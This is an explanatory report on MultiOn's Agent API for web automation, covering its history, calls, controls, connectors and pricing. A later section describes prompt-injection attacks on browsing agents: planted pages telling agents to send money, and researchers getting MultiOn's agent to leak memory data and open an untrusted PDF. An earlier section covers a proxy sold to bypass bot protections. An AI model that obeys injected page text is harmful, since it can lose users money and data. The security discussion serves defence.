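# MultiOn's Agent API and developer platform for web automation

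## What was MultiOn, and why did it open its agent to developers?

MultiOn was a California startup that built an AI agent for operating websites. If a user typed a request for a burger from somewhere nearby, for example, the agent went to a delivery site, clicked through the menus and filled in the forms. The company first offered the agent to individuals in January 2023 as a browser extension. In spring 2024 it began selling programmers and other companies access to the same agent through its Agent API. By the end of that year it had announced that it would focus only on consumers. Most of the information about the platform comes from MultiOn's own documentation, price lists, blog posts and newsletters. Some also comes from interviews with the founders and posts by partners and investors.

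### Working through the page

A browsing agent is software in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) reads web pages and then clicks, types and scrolls to carry out an instruction. MultiOn said on its website that its agents could "use the Internet much like a human can".

Div Garg, one of MultiOn's two founders, described how the agent worked in a July 2023 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*. The agent ran in a loop. One component condensed the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, into a short text. A planning model, usually GPT-4 at the time, used this text and the user's instruction to produce the next action. The action was written in MultiOn's own small command language instead of ordinary program code, so that the system could check each command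 for anything malicious before turning it into a click or a keystroke. After the page changed, the loop started again.

Labenz had tried the extension that morning, asking it to add a colleague to a GitHub project. It found the right page and the colleague's username, then got stuck because the invite button wouldn't work until someone clicked the search result. Labenz clicked it himself, and the agent carried on the next time it read the page.

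Labenz was impressed that he could skip using GitHub's API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. To use it, a developer has to get a key from GitHub, learn its particular requests and write code for them, then repeat the process for the next service. Many sites offer no API at all. A restaurant that takes bookings through a form on its website usually has no API, but a browsing agent can use the form. In MultiOn's extension, the agent also worked inside a browser where the user had already logged in, so it needed no separate key for each site. This is the basis for the broad claim on MultiOn's home page that its agents could complete tasks "in any web environment".

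The agent did not perform as well as claimed. A company that publishes an API more or less commits itself to a format, so the same request tends to get the same kind of answer. Website owners make no such commitment about their pages, which they redesign, put behind logins and protect with captchas (puzzles meant to keep bots out). The extension could hand such obstacles to the person watching. But Garg conceded that the agent's behavior might vary if a user gave it the same task ten times, and he named reliability and predictability as the main problems still to solve. Such variation is much harder to accept for a company running the agent unattended inside its own product than for an enthusiast watching a demo.

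MultiOn's remedy for missing APIs was itself an API, but developers had to learn only this one. A developer's program sent MultiOn an instruction in plain English, normally with a web address, and MultiOn's agent carried it out on the site. The first example in MultiOn's *Documentation* asks for the top comment on the top post at Hacker News, a technology forum. The company also supplied SDKs, code libraries that let developers call the API from a programming language without assembling each web request by hand. MultiOn's *Client SDKs* lists them for Python and TypeScript.

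### Founders and backers

Garg was a doctoral student in AI at Stanford, working on language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Omar Shaya had led teams building AI products at Microsoft and Meta before going to Stanford's business school. The two met in 2022 in an AI class that Garg had created, and Garg then dropped out of his doctorate. Accounts of how the project began differ slightly. Krishnan (2024), in *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant*, traces the idea to Shaya in March 2022 and says work began that July. Garg told Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter, in early 2024 that he had built the agent on evenings and weekends by "hacking ChatGPT", before OpenAI gave programmers official access. Both accounts date the limited launch of the browser extension to January 2023.

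Demonstrations of the agent booking flights and ordering dinner spread widely online. By November 2023, according to Krishnan, more than 30,000 people were on the waitlist for the next launch. Most of them seem to have wanted a personal assistant, and Krishnan said the next product would be a mobile app. In July 2023, Garg had told Carrier Management (2023) that the agent should become "something like your personal AI friend". The company had six full-time staff in early 2024, according to Garg.

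MultiOn named its investors in a company announcement around the turn of 2024. General Catalyst, a large venture capital firm, led the group, which also included Amazon's Alexa Fund, Samsung Next, Maven Ventures, individuals from OpenAI and early backers of DeepMind. Krishnan's article appeared on Amazon's developer site, so its enthusiasm may reflect Amazon's investment in MultiOn.

The announcement doesn't include the amount they invested, and the available figures come from weak sources that disagree. NeuronFeed puts disclosed funding at about $5 million and dates the latest seed round to April 2024. It also lists Forerunner Ventures as a backer, although MultiOn does not. A portfolio page on Contra, a site where freelancers show their work, gives a figure of $20 million at a $100 million valuation. The two figures might describe different rounds, but no company statement or major news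 report confirms either, so the total is best treated as unknown. Garg's remarks give only the rough timing. He told Labenz in July 2023 that a seed round was under way, and he said in early 2024 that the company was thinking of raising more because it was short of computing power.

### Developers who were already there

The spring 2024 launch widened access to an API that some developers could already use. Ecosyste.ms' *MultiOn API*, an automated index of open-source projects, gives June 15, 2023 as the creation date of the company's public code repository. Within about two weeks of that date, Spark AI's *Meet the Next Gen of AI Agents that Automates Tasks Autonomously*, an admiring newsletter issue, reported that MultiOn had "just released an API" for people who wanted to build their own agents.

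Developers next gained access to MultiOn through LangChain, a company whose software library many programmers were then using to build applications on language models. In a joint post, the two companies announced that LangChain users could add MultiOn to their agents in three lines of code; Makai (2023), in *MultiOn x LangChain*, dates the post to August 15, 2023. The integration was thin. In LangChain's published code, one function opens a browser tab with an instruction and an address, and a second sends further instructions to the same tab. Still, it made the agent available to many professional software developers. The post's examples included a program that wished the user's Facebook friends a happy birthday every day and another that joined a group text chat and booked the dinner.

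MultiOn also hosted several hackathons where developers built specialized tools on the API. Access was still partial, with MultiOn asking interested developers to request it on its website, and Garg described the API to Cerebral Valley as "currently in preview". On the weekend of March 23, 2024, MultiOn was still planning to give API credits to contestants at a hackathon run by the French AI company Mistral.

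### The case for selling the agent

In Krishnan's January 2024 article, Shaya said the API was "saving developers potentially months of work", time they could spend on the part of their product they cared about. Garg told Cerebral Valley that developers wanted to build on MultiOn's agent because web agents are very hard to build from scratch.

Neither founder offered a measurement, and "months" is a seller's estimate, but it is believable. A developer starting from nothing would need to build some version of everything in the loop that Garg had described to Labenz, from compressing the page to checking the commands, and then keep it working as sites changed. After MultiOn had worked on this for more than a year, Garg still said that accuracy needed the most work. That difficulty helps explain why a developer might prefer to buy the agent, though it also means the agent on sale was unfinished.

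Opening the agent to developers appealed to MultiOn because the agent was general. In Shaya's view, most AI products served a single industry or kind of task, whereas MultiOn's handled everyday errands on any site. MultiOn's product page showed the same agent ordering from Amazon, sending a calendar invitation, booking a flight and operating the control panel of Amazon's cloud service. The company could therefore build the agent once and let other firms turn it into many products. An airline might put the agent on its website to find customers the cheapest flight. A travel-comparison site could let visitors complete a booking without leaving, and the maker of a voice-controlled gadget could have the agent call a car. Developers would pay for the amount they used.

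MultiOn planned to earn this income in addition to money from consumers. Krishnan reported that it was considering two consumer plans, an ad-free subscription and a free version that would earn commissions by steering purchases. Garg called the consumer market "high risk and high reward". Selling to developers looks like a partial hedge against that risk, since an airline or a gadget maker brings its own customers, though neither founder described it that way.

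Data may have been another motive. Garg told Labenz that MultiOn had already collected 50,000 samples of the agent's interactions with websites and was starting to train its own model on them, so that use of the product would improve it. An agent embedded in dozens of other companies' services would interact with far more of the web than one running in a few thousand browsers. The launch announcement does not mention this motive, so it is a guess.

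MultiOn continued to serve consumers while it opened its agent to developers. Garg told Cerebral Valley about the company's goals for the year, which all concerned the personal assistant, and then introduced the developer program with the word "separately". A few weeks after the API went live, MultiOn doubled the number of queries that subscribers to its paid Pro plan could make.

### The opening in spring 2024

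MultiOn's post announcing the launch is undated, but it most likely dates from the end of March or the first half of April 2024. Its heading, *EOY Team and Business Updates*, suggests December, which doesn't match the text, where MultiOn says developers can start building with the Agent API "starting today". The post mentions an improved Playground, a web page where anyone could try the agent without writing code. MultiOn's newsletter for the week of March 23 listed the Playground as "coming soon", and its newsletter for the week of April 7 called the Agent API "now live" and invited readers to discover the Playground. The post also mentions a few early customers who had already built the API into their devices and apps, which suggests that some developers had access for some time before the announcement.

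The April newsletter presented guides and "initial" SDKs for Python and TypeScript. These were the first for the new version of the API, but an earlier MultiOn package page had already offered Python and JavaScript libraries that could be used from LangChain.

The same newsletter announced that MultiOn had reached one million queries. The company had reported 500,000 queries and 10,000 beta users in the week of March 16, and 800,000 queries a week later, though that later issue also repeated the previous week's figure of half a million. These are the company's own counts for the whole product, including the browser extension, so they are weak evidence of demand for the API. Four-fifths of the million queries came before the company declared the API live, and MultiOn did not break out how many came from developers' programs. In these newsletters, it also did not define a query or report how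 many queries ended with the task done.

In its newsletter for the week of May 26, MultiOn announced that it had halved the API's prices. It had also made the Playground interactive, so users could click around in the browser running on MultiOn's servers, and added login support for major services such as LinkedIn and Amazon. An agent on a remote server needs login support because it starts without the logins that an agent in the user's own browser can use. When Labenz raised this issue in July 2023, Garg said the company had "cracked this problem" but would not yet explain how. Ten months later, the company was still adding login support service by service.

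In June, MultiOn's newsletter introduced retrieve as a new call that extracts information from a web page and returns it in a structured form, such as a list of every Hacker News post with its title, author and score. MultiOn's *Release Notes* (2024) record that a "new retrieve" with better speed and accuracy went live on June 14, which suggests that an earlier version had existed. MultiOn's *Introducing Retrieve API* explains that, after the platform launched, many developers told the company that acting on websites was only half of what they needed. MultiOn had sold the Agent API as a tool for carrying out tasks, but their programs also had to read websites, for instance to compare prices for a shopping assistant or compile lists of sales prospects.

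## How did another program run the agent, and what control did it keep?

By mid-June 2024, developers had three main ways to call MultiOn's agent. Browse ran a task until it ended or needed input. Step moved a task forward under the control of the developer's own code. Retrieve extracted data from a page.

### One task from start to finish

To use browse, a developer signed up on MultiOn's site and created an API key, a secret code that identified the account. The developer's program then sent this key with the instruction and the starting address. If the developer left out the address, the agent started at Google, according to *Browse*, MultiOn's reference page for this call.

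For the Hacker News request in MultiOn's documentation, the agent made a plan, opened the site and worked through its pages. It stopped when it finished, needed more information or reached 20 steps, a default limit that the developer could change. MultiOn then returned a message (in this case, the top comment), the address of the page where the agent stopped, a session identifier and a status.

The status had three possible values. DONE meant the agent considered the task complete, and ASK_USER meant it needed an answer from someone. CONTINUE meant there was more to do, so a program presumably received it when the agent reached its step limit.

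DONE meant only that the agent had judged the task complete. MultiOn labeled this version of the agent a beta and told developers to "verify outputs". A program that booked restaurant tables, for instance, would have needed other evidence of the booking, such as a confirmation email.

The session identifier let a program continue where the agent had left off. In one of MultiOn's examples, a program first instructs the agent to follow the company's account on X, the social network. The program then makes a second call with the same identifier and an instruction to post "Hello world, I love @MultiOn_AI!"

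### Taking one step at a time

During a browse call, the developer's program could not control the agent until it stopped. For closer control, the program could create a session at a chosen web address and then call step. MultiOn's *Step Session* describes this call as taking an instruction "for the next step". After each reply, the program could send the same instruction again, change it, ask a person a question or close the session.

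MultiOn's sample code is a short loop that repeats one instruction while the status is CONTINUE. It leaves the other two cases to the developer, with a comment marking where to "do something" about each. A travel site could have shown a customer the fare there before the agent went any further.

This control was limited because the reply came after each step. The reply contained the status, a message, the current address and, on request, a screenshot, but no field for the agent's next planned action. MultiOn also documented no call for approving an action in advance. The developer's code could therefore keep the agent from taking another step, but if the agent pressed a "buy" button, the code received the reply only after the click. The best protection was a narrow instruction, such as telling the agent to choose a flight and stop before payment.

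### Whose browser, and whose logins

By default, the browser ran on MultiOn's servers, as did the agent. MultiOn's *Sessions* calls this a remote session and describes each one as "fully isolated" from the others. A session lasted until the developer closed it or ten minutes passed without activity. That was enough time for a program to reply to the agent, but a customer who took 15 minutes to answer an ASK_USER question would probably have found that the session had expired.

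The alternative was local mode, in which the agent still ran on MultiOn's servers and only the browser was on the user's computer. According to MultiOn's *Browser Extension*, the user installed the extension in Chrome, signed in to MultiOn and turned on a setting called "API Enabled". A developer's program could then direct the agent in that browser, where the user might already be logged in to email, a shop or a social network. The agent needed the contents of the pages it worked on, so those contents had to reach MultiOn's servers.

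MultiOn's early *Get Started* guide said that sessions in general kept "high levels of security" and did not share data with one another. The security note in the later guide applies only to remote sessions. The narrower wording fits the design, since a session in someone's everyday browser can't be isolated from the accounts open in it.

After MultiOn added login support to the Playground in May 2024, users could also be logged in to their accounts in a browser on MultiOn's servers. But the two worked examples for developers that need an account, posting on X and ordering from Amazon, both use local mode. A company that followed these examples would have had to ask each of its customers to install MultiOn's extension.

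Remote sessions also had an optional proxy, an intermediary that hides where web traffic comes from. It gave each session a new residential IP address, the kind that internet providers assign to homes, so the traffic appeared to come from a household instead of a data center. MultiOn said the purpose was "to bypass IP blocks and bot protections" and listed the feature on the front page of its documentation among the reasons to choose the platform. Using the proxy slowed the agent's responses slightly.

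Websites set up such barriers to keep out automated visitors, and many also forbid scraping (the automated copying of their pages) in their terms of use. A developer who got past the barriers may therefore have breached those terms, depending on the site and the task. MultiOn's instructions for the proxy don't cover this risk.

### Collecting a clothing catalog

To use retrieve, the developer described the information they wanted in plain English and, preferably, named the fields to fill. Retrieve returned the result as JSON, a standard text format for structured data, or Markdown, a simple format for readable documents. By default, it returned at most 100 items. It could run alone or inside a session the agent was already using.

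MultiOn's longest example collects details of men's clothing from the website of the fashion retailer H&M. The first request is for the name, price, colors, purchase link and image link of every item. As the guide predicts, the first few items are complete, but many of the rest have missing details or broken images.

The images were missing because H&M's site loads them only as a visitor scrolls down. By default, Retrieve read the whole page, including the parts below the visible area, without scrolling, so those images never loaded. Two options fixed this. One scrolled to the bottom of the page, for up to five seconds, before collecting anything. The other included elements produced by the page's scripts, and MultiOn recommended it for capturing image addresses. Both were off by default, and the second slowed the request. A developer who needed only a sample could save time by setting the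 limit to ten items.

MultiOn had said in its June 2024 newsletter that retrieve was "designed to adapt to dynamic content". In the H&M example, the developer had to do some of the adapting by noticing the gaps, working out what caused them and choosing the right options. This was still far less work than writing a scraper for H&M's page code, and such a scraper might break at the next redesign.

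The catalog runs over many pages, and MultiOn shows two ways to collect them. The first is a loop inside one session. The program retrieves the data from the current page, calls step with the instruction "Keep clicking on the next page button", and repeats until the agent's message contains "last page".

That test is fragile because the message is free text from a language model. If the agent wrote "there are no more products" instead, the loop would continue, and the developer would pay for each extra action. The sample code includes a comment that developers "can implement better way of checking". The loop also doesn't check the status, so it would miss an ASK_USER.

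The second method sends ten retrieve calls at once, one for each of the first ten pages. It works because H&M puts the page number in the web address, so the program can write the addresses itself. No agent has to find the "next" button, and a failure on one page doesn't hold up the others. MultiOn said this would "massively speed up" the job. The loop is still necessary on sites that require a click to reach the next page.

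### Watching and steering the agent

Apart from the status, screenshots were the most direct check on what the agent had done. A program could request one with most calls, or fetch one from an open session at any time. *Building an Autonomous Web Agent*, a lesson from the online course provider DeepLearning.AI, has students write a simple program that uses MultiOn's API to start a session with screenshots on and can close all open sessions. A person can often see at a glance from a screenshot that the agent is on the wrong page, but an unattended program can use the image only if the developer adds something to interpret it.

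Python developers could also connect AgentOps, an outside monitoring service. MultiOn said AgentOps provided session replays and figures on costs, delays and failures. Replays help developers work out why a task failed, but only after the agent has acted.

Skills, which were plain-language rules for how the agent should behave on particular websites, came closer to setting limits in advance. A user could write them on a profile page without code. MultiOn suggested using them to "add security guardrails for sensitive tasks". For example, a user might have told the agent never to send a LinkedIn message without asking first.

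Such a rule is weaker than a permission setting, which blocks an action whatever the model produces. A rule in plain language is text that the model may fail to follow. Nothing in MultiOn's description of Skills suggests that separate software enforced them. The extension's change log also lists a fix for a fault in saving Skills, as well as repairs to step sessions and to the reliability of local mode.

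### Buying a book on Amazon

In MultiOn's Amazon example, a developer needed only two browse calls to have the agent buy a book in the user's own Chrome. The instruction in the first call was "Add the Three Body Problem book to my cart". The second call continued the session with "Check out and purchase the book".

Neither instruction mentions an edition, a seller or a maximum price. Between the calls, the program prints the agent's message but doesn't check the status, take a screenshot or ask anyone to confirm. Splitting the job into two calls creates an obvious place for a confirmation, which a careful developer would have added. The agent then had up to 20 steps to get through the checkout by itself.

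As printed, the Amazon purchasing example would stop with an error before reaching the checkout. Its second call takes the session identifier from `followResponse`, a variable from the example about following MultiOn on X that the Amazon program never defines. The correct variable is `cartResponse`. The mistake suggests that nobody at MultiOn ran the published version of the example.

*Node.js SDK*, MultiOn's guide for TypeScript developers, gives a default timeout of 60 seconds. A task that used all 20 steps would have had to average no more than three seconds a step to finish in time. The guide doesn't specify whether the agent also stopped when the SDK timed out.

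The SDK automatically resent a request, up to twice by default, if MultiOn's server returned certain errors, such as a timeout, too many requests or an internal fault. This is harmless for a request to read Hacker News, but it could duplicate an order. If the agent bought the book and the server then failed before replying, the SDK would receive an error and send "Check out and purchase the book" again.

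This risk is inferred from the documented settings, and no MultiOn customer is known to have experienced it. The agent might have found an empty cart on the second attempt and stopped, but nothing similar would have stopped it from repeating a social media post or email.

NodeOps' *Reliability* says that the company's SDK for hosted computing environments never silently resends a request that the server may already have processed, because doing so could create a second environment or charge the customer twice. Software makers often prevent such duplicates by giving each request a unique label so that the server can recognize a repeat, but MultiOn's browse call had no documented field for one. Developers using MultiOn could set the number of retries to zero, which was the sensible choice for any task that involved buying, sending or posting something.

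### Instructions hidden in web pages

The controls described so far guard against an agent's own mistakes. Prompt injection is a different danger, in which someone places text in a web page or message and the agent wrongly obeys it as an instruction. A browsing agent is exposed to this because its work requires reading pages written by strangers.

Garg acknowledged the problem in Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc*, an interview from early 2025 about his next company. He described a website that instructs visiting agents to send money to a link, and added, "I've actually seen this happen before at MultiOn". He didn't say whether it happened in a test or to a customer, or whether anyone lost money. He wanted guardrails around payments and account access, possibly including audits, explicit user authorization and a second proof of identity.

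Outside researchers had judged MultiOn's agent more harshly, calling it powerful "but also extremely vulnerable". In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed posts on Reddit that led agents to websites they controlled that contained instructions for the agents. The attacks required no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers got MultiOn's agent to reveal private data from its memory, and in earlier tests it reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF.

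In March 2024, MultiOn told Pro subscribers that the agent could remember their preferences well enough to reorder their "regular coffee". Li and colleagues warned that the agent might keep credit card details from one purchase in its memory long afterwards, without the user knowing.

The researchers also considered MultiOn "an ideal target" for an attack that sends fraudulent emails from the victim's own account, because the Chrome extension gave the agent access to an inbox the user was already logged in to. The paper's introduction lists MultiOn among the agents they manipulated into sending such emails, but according to the detailed account, the service was offline by the time they ran those tests. They used Anthropic's Computer Use instead, and the attack worked in all ten trials. The paper gives no success rates for MultiOn on any attack, so it shows that the agent was vulnerable but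 not how often an attack would have worked.

The researchers recommended that agents visit only approved websites and ask the user before opening a new site or downloading a file. MultiOn's API had no documented setting for either. A developer using step could have built a rough version of the site restriction, because each reply included the current address. The program could close the session if the agent left the approved sites, but the agent would already have read the page by then.

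Newer models resist crude attacks much better. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), handwritten injections failed in all 16 scored attempts against each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The sample is small, and the attacks didn't adapt to the agent they targeted.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested injections found on real websites against agents running seven models. In their original wording, the injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4% of tasks. The researchers then let an automated attacker study each failure and revise the text, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to about 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2, an open model from China. An attacker on the open web wouldn't normally see a victim's agent fail in such detail, but anyone can practice against a publicly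 available model first.

Attacks that tried to make the agent change something, rather than just alter its answer, worked less often against the two most resistant models, succeeding about 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. Those rates are still high for an agent that can send email or place orders. Chen and colleagues also found that models didn't always resist attacks they could recognize. In about three-quarters of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked separately.

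## Who built on the Agent API, for what, and at what price?

MultiOn named only one customer when it launched the Agent API, the maker of an electronic walking cane. There is no sign that the planned feature reached the cane's users. Several software companies published ways to connect their products to the agent, and developers had sample programs to copy. This evidence doesn't show how many businesses paid for the API or how much they spent.

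### The walking cane

CAN Go, made by CAN Mobilities, is a cane with a built-in phone, microphone, speakers and GPS. In its launch post, MultiOn said CAN was already "using Agent API" to let older people get things done from the cane, and gave it as an example of customers who had "already built" the API into their devices and apps. But MultiOn also wrote that the API "will enable" the cane to book a ride or order food. CAN most likely had a prototype, or had at least started work on one, and wasn't yet offering the feature to the public.

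Descriptions of the cane from before the launch don't list ordering as a feature. AT&T (2023), which provides the wireless connection, listed fall detection, emergency calls and a flashlight among the cane's features. *Why use an ordinary cane when you can have one*, a hands-on article from early 2024 reposted by BusinessGhana, describes similar features on a cane that cost $400, plus $20 a month after the first year.

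The best evidence of what the cane's voice assistant could do comes from an owner's undated answer in Best Buy's *Questions & Answers*. The owner could ask it to phone approved contacts, answer questions or read a story, and said the developers added features every few months. The answer doesn't mention rides or meals. Neither does AT&T Business' *AI-powered assistive technology*, a customer story about the cane, though it is about the wireless connection. The owner's answer isn't a complete list of features, so CAN may have released ordering later or tested it with a few people. Still, meal ordering would be easy to advertise, and it is odd that no seller seems to have advertised it.

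Logging in was also a practical obstacle, because ride and food delivery services usually require an account. The cane had no Chrome browser for MultiOn's extension, so the agent would have needed a remote session logged in to the customer's account. MultiOn announced login support for its Playground only in late May 2024, some weeks after the launch. MultiOn might have made a private arrangement for CAN, but neither company described one.

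MultiOn's post also mentions AT&T, whose collaboration was with CAN. AT&T's announcement doesn't mention MultiOn, and nothing suggests that the two companies worked together.

MultiOn ended the post by inviting readers to join "Fortune 500 companies, startups, and researchers at leading academic institutions" in using the API, but it named none of them. The Fortune 500 claim would be true even if only a few engineers at those companies had tried the API, so it isn't evidence that any of the companies put the agent into a product.

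### Connecting other AI systems to the agent

Most of what outsiders built on the API came from companies that made tools for building AI agents. Their connectors let a developer's own language model call MultiOn's agent as a tool. The developer's model handled the conversation with the user, determined when a task required a website, sent the agent an instruction, and used the result.

LangChain's *MultiOn Toolkit* gives the calling model three tools to create, update and close a session in the user's Chrome browser. In the worked example, a user asks an OpenAI model to use MultiOn to explain AlphaCodium, a recent system for writing code. The model opens a session and updates it four times. Its final answer is so general that it could describe almost any coding assistant, and ends by recommending AlphaCodium's website. The example shows that the connection worked, but gives little evidence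 that the agent found useful information.

LangChain warns developers in a security note in its *MultionToolkit* that these tools give an agent access to the user's browser. A developer using them had to trust both the model calling the tools and MultiOn's agent, because a bad instruction from the model could lead MultiOn's agent to act in the user's accounts.

LlamaIndex, which makes another library for building applications on language models, published a smaller connector. The code in LlamaIndex's *Multion* has one browsing function, which always runs in local mode. A developer could try it on a laptop with MultiOn's extension installed, but to use it in a public service, they would have had to change the code or get every customer to install the extension.

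CrewAI's *MultiOn Tool*, a connector for software that coordinates several agents, used MultiOn's servers by default and limited each call to three steps unless the developer raised the limit. Composio's *Use multionai with AI Agents* offered similar access, including separate actions for taking screenshots and listing open sessions.

MultiOn built a connection to AgentOps, a monitoring service, into its Python SDK, so a developer only had to supply an AgentOps key for the service to record each run automatically. AgentOps' *MultiOn* describes the work as a collaboration between the two companies, but AgentOps didn't use the agent to build anything.

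Mem0, a company that sells memory for AI applications, published two examples in which its software gave MultiOn's agent facts about the user. In the first, Mem0 stores a short biography of its co-founder Deshraj Yadav. Given a request for research papers, a program searches the biography for the most relevant facts, adds them to the instruction and sends everything to `browse`, so the agent doesn't have to remember Yadav's interests.

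The second example is a travel assistant that answers each question twice, with and without the stored preferences. One question is "Show me flight details for it", which only makes sense if the memory identifies the destination. Mem0 doesn't print the answers, so a reader can see how to add memory but not how much it helped.

These connectors show that other companies thought some of their users might want a browsing agent. The connectors took little work to build, and LlamaIndex's has fewer than 30 lines, most of them instructions for the calling model. LangChain made its own well before the API's public launch. None of the companies gave figures for how often people used its connector. In *Next Gen Web AI Agents*, the front page of its public code repository, MultiOn said the API was "rapidly becoming the go-to solution for developers worldwide", but it gave no figures to support this.

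### A course, a cookbook and a hackathon

The DeepLearning.AI lesson shows the agent's work in more detail than the connector examples do. The instructor first asks for a list of the site's courses, and the agent scrolls down the page to compile it. The agent then looks for a course on a chosen subject, stops to ask which of several matches to open, and summarizes that course.

Subscribing to a newsletter on a page run by the course provider proved harder. The instructor gave the agent a name, email address, country and job title, and told it to click the subscribe button when it saw one. The agent filled in the name and email address, then stopped, probably because it had reached the lesson's limit of ten steps. When told to continue, it chose the country but missed the job title. The instructor had to point this out and then answer another question before the agent finished the form. The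 instructor acknowledged that the agent could forget steps or need more guidance.

The lesson gave the API useful publicity among people learning to build agents. But students got a ready-made client and an API key loaded by the lesson's code, so they could finish the lesson without becoming MultiOn customers.

MultiOn kept a cookbook of its own examples on GitHub. It listed programs for collecting data from LinkedIn, booking accommodation on Airbnb, reserving restaurant tables and analyzing news, along with the Mem0 travel assistant. Another program was meant to deploy a "swarm" of web agents. Developers could copy these as starting points, but they are demonstrations of what someone might build.

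Hackathons introduced developers to the API, but Krishnan described only one project, a price comparison tool for a travel agent, and only as something a developer "could" build. MultiOn was paying to attract developers, since it promised API credits for the Mistral hackathon, but that promise doesn't show how many contestants spent the credits or kept using the API afterward.

### The uses MultiOn advertised

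On its product page, MultiOn suggested using the API for financial and government services, shopping and travel sites, and smart devices. Banks and government offices could have the agent fill in complicated forms and gather PDFs from several online sources.

CAN is the only customer MultiOn named in any of these markets. The company called the examples "just a sample" of what the agent could do, but it did not link any named shop, travel site, bank or government office to the API.

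Shopping and travel looked like the best uses for the agent. An online seller might earn enough from a booking to pay for the agent's work, and a customer could check the final price before paying. Filling out forms was much riskier, because a wrong answer on a tax or loan application can be costly and is hard to spot among dozens of correct ones. MultiOn also told developers to verify the agent's outputs, and checking every field would use up much of the time saved.

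### The price list

MultiOn charged developers by the request. The following prices come from MultiOn's *Agent API Pricing*.

| Plan | Number of requests | Price per request | Minimum spend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 to 999,999 | $0.04 | None |
| Premium | 2,000,000 to 9,999,999 | $0.025 | $50,000 |
| Custom | Over 10,000,000 | By arrangement | Not stated |
| Retrieve only | Any number | $0.01 | None |

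Premium's annual minimum of $50,000 equals the price of two million requests, the number at which the plan begins, so it affected only customers who made fewer. A Premium customer who made 1.5 million requests would still have owed $50,000, or about 3.3 cents per request. The table gives no period for the request counts, but the annual minimum suggests that they also cover a year.

MultiOn listed no price for one million to just under two million requests. At the Basic rate, a customer's bill would have reached $50,000, the Premium minimum, at 1.25 million requests. Beyond that point, the customer would have saved money by paying the Premium minimum, if MultiOn allowed it. The gap may be a mistake, or MultiOn may have expected to negotiate with customers of that size.

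These are almost certainly the prices after MultiOn halved them in May 2024. MultiOn didn't give the old or new prices when it announced the cut, but the table must be from after it because it lists a separate price for retrieve, which MultiOn introduced in June. If MultiOn halved both main rates and didn't change them again, Basic previously cost $0.08 a request and Premium $0.05.

MultiOn said a request "typically means an action that MultiOn takes on a webpage". In its example, buying a book on Amazon might take five requests: search, open the book's page, add it to the cart, check out and purchase. That would cost $0.20 on Basic or $0.125 on Premium. The Amazon program in MultiOn's documentation needs only two browse calls to buy a book, so the company was evidently counting the agent's actions rather than the developer's API calls.

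Such prices would have been manageable for a cane with a $20 monthly subscription. If each ride or meal order took ten actions, ten orders a month would have cost CAN $4 on Basic, a fifth of that fee.

Retrieve was cheaper still. Collecting ten pages of H&M's catalog with ten separate calls would have cost $0.10, if each call counted as one request. Clicking through the pages would have added one step per page, at $0.04 each on Basic, for a total of $0.50. That total assumes that customers who mixed retrieve with other calls still got the one-cent rate. The label "Retrieve API only" could mean they didn't, in which case the same job would have cost $0.80.

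### Paying for mistakes

Because MultiOn charged by action, developers presumably also paid for requests in which the agent opened the wrong page or clicked a button that didn't work.

If MultiOn billed each step as one request, a browse call that used all 20 of its default steps would have cost $0.80 on Basic. The two-call Amazon program could have used 40 steps and cost $1.60, eight times the company's estimate for a book. Even if nothing went wrong, a 30-field form would have cost $1.20 at one action per field and needed a higher step limit.

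The price list contains no refund for failed tasks, and MultiOn's guides to the main calls don't mention one. They also give no success rate for the API, so a developer couldn't work out the likely cost of a completed task in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts to buy a book succeeded in five actions and the other half failed after 20. Each book bought would then have cost an average of $1.00 in requests on Basic, instead of the $0.20 for a successful attempt alone. Developers would have needed the real figures to set a price for customers.

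Developers had some control over the bill because they could lower the step limit. Browse also reported how many steps it had taken, so a program could keep a running total. The connectors made this harder because another model decided when to call the agent. LlamaIndex's connector has that model repeat its instruction whenever the agent returns CONTINUE. Each repeat could start another 20 steps, and the connector has no spending limit. CrewAI's default of three steps was safer because it capped each call at $0.12 on Basic, though its model could also call again.

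Developers may have paid for each of the SDK's automatic retries. MultiOn didn't explain how it billed retries.

Charging only for successful tasks would have moved these costs to MultiOn, which was better placed to reduce them. But someone would have had to decide what counted as success, and the API's only built-in indicator of success was DONE, which the agent itself reported.

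## How did the platform fit the move to agent infrastructure, and what became of it?

MultiOn was an early provider of agent infrastructure, meaning services for developers who build agents. It left that business in December 2024, when its founders parted, and neither founder is known to have kept the Agent API running. By late 2026, developers could buy most of what the API had offered from Amazon, Cloudflare or several startups, often in separate pieces and sometimes for much less.

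### The parts of a browsing agent

An agent that books restaurant tables through ordinary websites needs a browser, running on the developer's machine or someone else's. It also needs software to run its loop of reading the page and acting on it, and a model, preferably one trained to operate computers. Most developers will want monitoring too, so they can see what the agent did when a booking goes wrong.

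MultiOn sold the browser, the loop and the model as one service, with a single price per request. For monitoring, it offered screenshots and the connection to AgentOps. In its documentation, MultiOn called the product "the Motor Cortex layer for AI", after the part of the brain that controls movement. Another company's AI could decide what to do, and MultiOn's agent would carry it out in the browser.

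Buying everything together saved developers a lot of work but tied them to MultiOn's choices. A better model from another company didn't help them until MultiOn adopted it. Developers who already had a good agent loop couldn't rent just the browser, because MultiOn's price list had no browser-only option.

### Buying them separately

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that speeds up and protects websites, sells the browser by itself. Developers control it directly from their own code through standard programming libraries, so they decide every click but have to supply the loop and the model.

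Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell developers models that can operate computers. Anthropic introduced its version in 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). These models receive a screenshot and return a proposed action, such as a click at a certain point. The developer's software performs the action, so it can first check the action or ask a person to approve it, which MultiOn's step call didn't allow.

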